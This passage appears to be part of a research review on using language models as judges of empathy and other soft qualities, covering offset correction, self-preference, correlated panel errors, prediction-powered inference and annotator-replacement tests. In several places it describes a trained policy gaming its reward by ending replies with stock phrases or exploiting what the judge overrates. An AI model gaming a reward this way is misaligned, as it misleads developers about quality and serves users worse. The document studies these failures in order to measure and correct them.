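Raters can agree well when a question names a specific behaviour. When Kumar and colleagues asked whether supporters turned the conversation to themselves, kappa was 0.52 to 0.82 between experts and 0.69 between Gemini and the experts. For unsolicited advice, it was 0.54 to 0.70 between experts and 0.66 between Gemini and the experts. But naming a behaviour isn't always enough, since experts reached only 0.37 to 0.47 on whether a supporter had used paraphrasing to show understanding. The study compared different questions, not the same question before and after rewriting, so the benefit of rewriting is an inference.

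Even with a better rubric, a reply can meet every criterion and still leave its recipient feeling unheard. If the rubric is used in training, a policy could learn to satisfy a question about exploring feelings by ending every reply with "How does that make you feel?"

### Subtracting a known offset

If a judge's empathy scores average 0.7 points above people's, a researcher can subtract 0.7 from each score. The researcher must measure this offset separately for each judge and each quality. In Badawi and colleagues' data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored empathy 0.64 too high, understanding 0.03 too high and informativeness 0.10 too low. Badawi and colleagues suggest this calibration for guidance and informativeness but want closer human oversight for empathy and safety.

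Subtracting a judge's average offset from its scores makes averages and pass marks more accurate, but it can't change the order of the replies. If a judge gave every reply a 5, subtracting an offset of 0.7 leaves them all tied at 4.3. An offset can also depend on who wrote the text. In the Japanese test of patient support, Gemini 2.5 Flash overrated the strongest model's dialogues and underrated those of the two small models, so subtracting its near-zero average offset would have corrected neither error.

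### Keeping judges away from their own family

The simplest protection against self-preference is to stop a judge from scoring text written by itself or a related model. Badawi and colleagues did this and their judges still inflated empathy scores, so the rule does not correct general leniency. It does protect against judges underrating their own answers as well as overrating them, and Yang and colleagues found that some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, underrate theirs.

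The rule also has a drawback, because each judge then scores a different set of models. The human average for empathy in Badawi's comparison ranged from 3.96 to 4.05 depending on which chatbot was left out, so part of any difference between two judges' averages comes from the replies they rated. A family name is also a poor guide to which models make similar errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest pair, with a correlation of 0.60.

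### Why nine judges can count as two

A panel averages the scores of several judges or takes a majority vote. This works well when each judge makes its own mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel. Kohli measures how far they do with a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges count as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. When φ is 0, nine judges count as nine votes. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so they counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

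The nine judges decided how two sentences were logically related, and 100 people had labelled each pair. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Using only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.9, because the best judges failed on the same hard items. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar figure for ten other judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and found that differences in family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the shared errors.

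Neither study used soft values, but Badawi's results show the same problem in empathy scores. A panel that averaged the four judges' scores would still rate empathy about 0.69 too high, and adding a fifth judge with the same tendency would barely change that error. Panels can reduce the effect of one judge's random errors or self-preference, but they cannot remove a bias that most members share. The models' shared errors about everyday norms suggest that such biases are common.

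### Training a judge on human ratings

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples that people have scored, so that it learns how those people use the scale. It can correct more than a constant offset because the model can learn which kinds of reply it overrates. Echo-N1's trained judges recognised human-sounding lines far better than general-purpose models did. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites several studies in which judges remained inaccurate after fine-tuning.

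A fine-tuned empathy judge can fail for two reasons. It learns its raters' mistakes along with their standards, so ratings from people who enjoy flattery will produce a judge that rewards it. It also learns from existing replies, so it may misjudge the new kinds that a policy soon produces in training. One of Echo-N1's reward models failed in this way.

### Disagreement and culture

A judge could predict how readers' ratings will divide instead of giving a single score. Researchers can ask it for the share of people likely to choose each score, or train it on full sets of ratings. A developer could then reject a reply that most people like but a fifth find hurtful. There is little evidence that judges can make such predictions for empathy or politeness. Disagreement within a panel of judges is a poor substitute, because its correlation with disagreement among people was only 0.30 in Kohli's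 main test.

An accurate prediction of the spread doesn't identify which users will be hurt. Naming a user's culture is meant to help identify them, but for everyday norms, neither naming the society nor using its language reliably made models' estimates more accurate. Ratings from the people concerned are a better safeguard. The judges that overrated the Xichangana stories would have failed a check against a small local sample, though they might have passed one that pooled all five communities.

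### Correcting an average with human labels

Researchers can also accept that the judge is biased and measure the bias on a random sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) contrasts it with the usual effort to build a better judge. In its simplest form,

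corrected average = judge's average on all replies − average of (judge's score − human score) on the sample

Suppose a judge's scores average 4.6 across 10,000 replies. People rate a random 200 of those replies, and their ratings average 0.7 below the judge's scores for the same replies. The corrected average is 4.6 − 0.7 = 3.9.

The arithmetic is the same as subtracting an offset, but the method also reports how uncertain the offset is. Suppose the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the gaps between judge and people have one of 0.87. The standard error is then approximately

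√(0.6²/10,000 + 0.87²/200) = √(0.00004 + 0.00378) = 0.062

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 3.78 to 4.02. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human ratings.

| Replies scored by the judge | Replies rated by people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 3.9 ± 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 3.9 ± 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 3.9 ± 0.06 |

A researcher who subtracted 0.7 and then treated all 10,000 scores as human ratings would report 3.9 ± 0.01, with a margin of error ten times too small. Ignoring the bias altogether is worse. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that when a judge was substantially biased, uncorrected intervals never contained the true value.

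### How much does the judge add?

The 200 human ratings could also stand alone. If they have a standard deviation of 1, their average is accurate to ± 0.14, so the judge's 10,000 scores have improved the estimate only from ± 0.14 to ± 0.12. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for this gain:

effective human ratings = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

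Here n is the number of human ratings, N is the number of replies the judge scored, and ρ is the correlation between judge and people. In the example ρ is 0.5, so the 200 ratings are equivalent to about 265. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using when it is below 0.2. Badawi's judges had correlations of about 0.5 with clinical raters on empathy, so their ρ² was about 0.25. By that standard, a judge that gives a single empathy score is barely worth adding to the human sample, although one that answers narrower questions might be worth adding.

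The correction works even if nobody knows why the judge is biased. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, which used artificial data, the judge favoured long text, and its scores showed no difference between a wordy version of a chatbot and a plainer one. Correcting the result with 15 human ratings per version put the plainer version 1.43 points ahead on a 25-point scale. Length control could also have helped, but only if someone had suspected that length was causing the bias.

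Another demonstration used real essays by English learners on four topics. Quality ratings from six judges, built by six companies, differed significantly between topics. The judges' average agreed well with a sample of human ratings (kappa 0.66), but the full set of human ratings showed no significant difference between topics. The panel had overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points and slightly underrated those about distance learning. Correcting with 30 human ratings per topic removed the false finding.

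The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings from biased judges were most common when kappa was between 0.8 and 0.9. This is probably because a consistent judge produces little random noise, so even a small bias towards one group of texts looks statistically significant.

The sample has to be random, and it must not include replies used to tune the judge's prompt, because the judge will seem more accurate on those than on the rest. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings for each condition being compared. Any bias in those ratings, such as a preference for flattery, will carry over into the corrected average.

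### Yes-or-no rubrics

Many of the narrower questions have yes-or-no answers, for which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a related correction. Suppose a judge decides that 73% of replies acknowledge the person's feelings. On a human-labelled sample, it accepts 95% of the replies that people accept and rejects 60% of those they reject. The corrected share is

(0.73 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.33 / 0.55 = 60%

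Fiedler warns that a small denominator magnifies errors in the numerator. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If it were 0.1, an error of 0.02 in the numerator would move the result by 20 percentage points. This is a particular risk for questions that judges answer badly, such as whether a reply dismisses someone's emotions.

### Why the correction doesn't repair a reward

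A corrected average describes 10,000 replies together, but training depends on which of several replies is better. Suppose the judge overrates specific, attentive replies by 0.2 and stock sympathetic ones by 1.2. If half the replies are of each kind, the average error is 0.7. Subtracting 0.7 from every score corrects the average but still leaves the stock replies overrated by 1.0 relative to the attentive ones.

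| Reply | People | Judge | Judge minus 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Stock sympathy | 3.5 | 4.7 | 4.0 |

The average in the last column is correct, at 3.85, but the stock reply still has the higher score. Subtracting 0.7 from both scores also leaves their GRPO advantages unchanged.

To correct the reward, a developer would have to predict the judge's error on each reply, for instance from the reply's length and wording. That amounts to training a new judge and needs many more human ratings than estimating one average. Developers can still use human-labelled samples during training to check whether the policy as a whole has improved and to decide when to stop.

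### Testing whether a judge may replace a rater

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Calderon, Reichart and Dror propose a different kind of test, for whether a judge is as good as one more human rater. At least three people rate 50 to 100 texts. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge matches the remaining raters about as well as that person did, with some allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the people left out.

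That test needs the same people to rate every text, which crowdworkers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each text, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement before and after. The judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance. For politeness ratings like those of Pei and Jurgens, agreement is 0.43 and disagreement is 0.57, so a judge could lower agreement by 0.057, to about 0.37, and still pass. About 100 texts were often enough for the test.

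Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with step-by-step reasoning and in 95 with each judge's best prompt. The task mattered more than the model. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.38 to 0.45 on moral conflicts described online. People agreed almost perfectly (0.90) on a dataset about loneliness, but replacing one of them with even the best judge lowered agreement to 0.61. No judge passed on that dataset or on one about persuasion.

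A judge can pass the test overall but fail it for one group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four judges passed when the test pooled all raters, but three of them failed when it used only Latinx raters. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend testing judges separately against each group whose views matter. They also offer a stricter version of the test, which a judge fails if its ratings are much more uniform than people's. Neither version can detect a mistake that the judge and the human raters both make.

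### How often must people check again?

A correction applies to the replies on which it was measured. Fiedler tested what happens when one is reused, with two models answering biology exam questions. Mistral Large scored 0.38 as a judge of Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 as a judge of Gemma 3's, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using a single correction for both models could produce a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

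A policy before and after training is much like two different models, and training pushes it towards whatever the judge overrates. Suppose the judge's average rating rises from 4.6 to 4.8 during training. If we subtract the old correction of 0.7, the average human rating seems to have risen from 3.9 to 4.1. But if the policy has learned to exploit the judge, and the gap between judge and human ratings is now 1.1, the human average has fallen to 3.7.

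Detecting the fall requires enough new human ratings. With 200 ratings at each check, the change in the gap has a margin of error of about 0.17, so a rise of 0.4 would be clear. With 30 ratings, the margin is about 0.44, so the same rise could be due to chance. Badawi's clinical raters needed 5 to 10 minutes for ten replies, so 200 replies would take one rater roughly two to three hours, or longer if each came from a different conversation.

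No published study seems to establish a schedule for these checks. Yang and colleagues advise repeating them periodically because judges change between versions. For training, it makes sense to collect new ratings for every version of the policy that might be released, and whenever the judge, its prompt or the intended users change or the judge's scores rise suddenly. Between checks, a second judge can be an inexpensive way to detect errors, but it will miss those it shares with the first.

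### Errors and remedies

| Error | Most useful remedy | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Vague or inconsistent scoring | Questions about observable behaviour | Whether the recipient felt understood |
| The same inflation for every reply | Subtracting an offset measured on human ratings | The order of the replies |
| Self-preference | Barring judges from their own family's text | General leniency and tastes shared across families |
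| One judge's random errors | A panel | Errors that most of the panel shares |
| Bias towards length or stock phrases, in an average | Correction with a random human-labelled sample | Scores of single replies, and preferences the raters share |
| The same bias, in a reward | Fine-tuning on human ratings of the policy's recent replies | New kinds of reply, and the raters' own mistakes |
| Cultural compression | Ratings from people in each culture | Differences within that culture |
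| Hidden disagreement | Predicting the spread of ratings, or testing each group | Which reply a particular user needs |
| A correction that training has made outdated | New human ratings of the current policy | Changes too small for the sample to detect |
| Flattery that judges and raters both like | Expert rubrics that penalise it, and measures of what users do afterwards | Disagreement among experts about what helps |
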